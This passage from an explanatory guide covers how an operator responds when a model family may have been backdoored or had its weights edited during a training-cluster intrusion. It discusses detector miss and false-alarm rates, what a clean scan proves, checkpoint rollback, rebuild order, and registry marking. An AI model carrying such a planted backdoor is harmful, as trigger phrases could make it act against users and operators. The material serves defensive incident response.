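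Zeng and colleagues studied a different kind of tampering, in which someone directly edits a few of a model's weights. They used AI agents to build a detector that doesn't need a clean copy of the model. It flagged 91.4% of the edited models, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If all nine models in the example were clean and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%. Pogorelec quotes one of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

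To look for edits made before anyone recorded a model's hash, the operator can compare the suspect model's weights with those of its last clean checkpoint. According to Pogorelec, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of tampering tends to make large changes in a few places.

#### How much a clean scan shows

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a probability $p$ that the intruder planted a backdoor in B1. If a scanner misses a share $m$ of backdoored models and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, the probability after a clean result is

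$$p' = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The table starts from a 10% chance and uses the results of Microsoft's scanner on fixed replies, taking its false-alarm rate as zero.

| Clean result from | Share of backdoors missed | Chance of a backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evaluation that backdoored and clean models pass equally often | 100% | 10% |
| The scanner, if the intruder used a kind of backdoor like those in its tests | 12% | 1.3% |
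| The scanner, if there is an even chance that the intruder used a kind it cannot detect | 56% | 5.9% |

The investigator rarely knows which of the last two rows applies. A clean scan can justify examining a model later or restricting it less tightly, but it should not clear the model. A positive result is more useful, especially if the scanner recovers a phrase that reliably triggers harmful behaviour, because the operator can then test every related model with that phrase.

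An operator cannot confidently repair a model even after finding its backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because existing methods can weaken a backdoor but cannot guarantee that they remove it entirely. If the operator still needs the model, it has to roll back or rebuild.

### Rolling back and rebuilding

B1 trained for 14 days, from 25 February to 10 March, and the intruder arrived on 3 March. The operator can return to the checkpoint from the end of 2 March, which keeps the first six days of training and leaves eight to repeat.

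Before resuming, the operator should verify the checkpoint against the hash it recorded outside C. The checkpoint needs to include the weights, the training software's internal state and its position in the data. The new run should use clean machines and verified code, packages and data, since training on poisoned data again would plant the backdoor again.

The operator then has to rebuild parents before children. The times below are invented.

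| Stage | Model | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | Its checkpoint from the end of 2 March | 8 days |
| 1 | A1 | B0 | Half a day |
| 2 | F2 | New B1 | 1 day |
| 2 | R2 | New B1 | 1 day |
| 2 | M1 | F1 and new A1 | Under an hour |
| 3 | Q1 | New F2 | Under an hour |
| 3 | S1 | New F2 as teacher | 3 days |
| 3 | T1 | New text written by new F2 | 2 days |
| 3 | P1 | F1, with new R2 scoring its answers | 2 days |

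M1 can be ready on the first day because it does not depend on B1. With enough machines to run jobs in parallel, the whole rebuild takes 12 days: eight for B1, one for F2 and three for S1. T1 needs a newly written dataset, since retraining it on the old F2's text would bring back the suspect data.

Booth and colleagues recommend retesting models after retraining. Each descendant needs its own test because a setting that suited the old B1 may not suit the new one. Comparing the old B1 with the clean new one may also show what the intruder planted, which could help outside users who still have copies of F2.

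#### Choosing how far back to go

If investigators later find that the intruder arrived on 28 February, the 2 March checkpoint is suspect too, and so is every model rebuilt from it. The operator would have to restart from the end of 27 February and repeat 11 days of training. Once the new B1 run completes its 1 March training, the operator would also have to rebuild F1 from that point before rebuilding M1 and P1.

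The operator could avoid this risk by using the 27 February checkpoint from the beginning, which would take three more days. Let $q$ be the chance that the earlier date is right. Starting from 2 March takes eight days, plus another 11 if that checkpoint proves unsafe, so the expected time is $8 + 11q$ days. Starting from 27 February takes 11 days, so the older checkpoint is the better choice if $q$ is above 3/11, or about 27%. This assumes that the operator gets the evidence about the date only after B1 is finished. The threshold is lower if the operator would also have to rebuild the descendants a second time.

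The same uncertainty affects which older model should handle customer service in the meantime. If B0 works well enough, it is a safer choice than F1 because it is clean whichever date is correct.

### Rebuilding everything or only some models

The case for rebuilding all nine models is that no test can rule out a backdoor. Rebuilding them all also avoids long arguments about which models are dangerous enough to replace, and ensures that no damaged model stays in use because someone cleared it by mistake.

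The main objection to rebuilding is the time and money it takes. The operator in the example loses less than two weeks, but repeating months of training on thousands of processors could cost many millions of dollars and delay other work. Rebuilding also protects the operator only if it has already found the tampered component. Otherwise, it may repeat the damage and have to pay for a second rebuild.

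A selective approach is usually better when the records are good. The operator can rebuild A1 and M1 straight away, because half a day of computing probably costs less than investigating them. It can retire S1 if nobody needs the experiment, which shortens the whole rebuild from 12 days to 11. It can begin rebuilding B1 while investigators look for evidence that would clear the original, and stop the rebuild if they find it.

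Even when rebuilding selectively, the operator should not keep a model in a sensitive role just because a scan found nothing. P1 can run commands on the company's machines, so the operator should replace it unless hard evidence shows it was not affected. The operator could keep M1's old version in restricted use for a day while preparing the new one.

The case for rebuilding everything from the last point known to be clean is stronger if many records are missing or nobody knows when the intruder got in. Without a full rebuild, the operator would have to choose which models to keep without knowing how they are connected to the intrusion.

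### What to write back into the records

Someone may use a suspect model again months later if its file is still in storage and nothing in the registry distinguishes it from its replacement. The operator should add the outcome to the registry entry for each model, as in this example for B1:

```
model         B1 final   sha256:70ad…
status        replaced; do not load or derive from
reason        trained on cluster C during incident 2026-03
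window used   3 to 17 March, revision 1
replaced by   B1-r2      sha256:e9c4…
old copy      locked; investigators only
decided by    employees 1184 and 2307, 2026-04-02
```

The replacement needs a new name so that readers of later records do not confuse the two versions. Its record should name the 2 March checkpoint as its parent, so that it will return to the affected set if a later change to the window requires it.

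Systems that load models should check each file's status by its hash and refuse to load any file marked as suspended or replaced. A converted copy has a different hash, so the operator also needs to mark quantised versions and saved container images that include the model. Labels such as "latest" should point to the replacement.

The operator should mark checkpoints and generated text as well as finished models. B1's checkpoints from 3 March onwards are also suspect, and an engineer might resume training from one. Another team could train on the text that F2 generated for T1 if it isn't marked. Restoring a backup can bring back a withdrawn file, so the operator should repeat the check after each restore.

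When the operator clears a model, its record should include the evidence, who approved the clearance and the exposure window they assumed. If that window later changes, the operator can find every clearance that relied on the old dates and suspend those models until someone has rechecked them.
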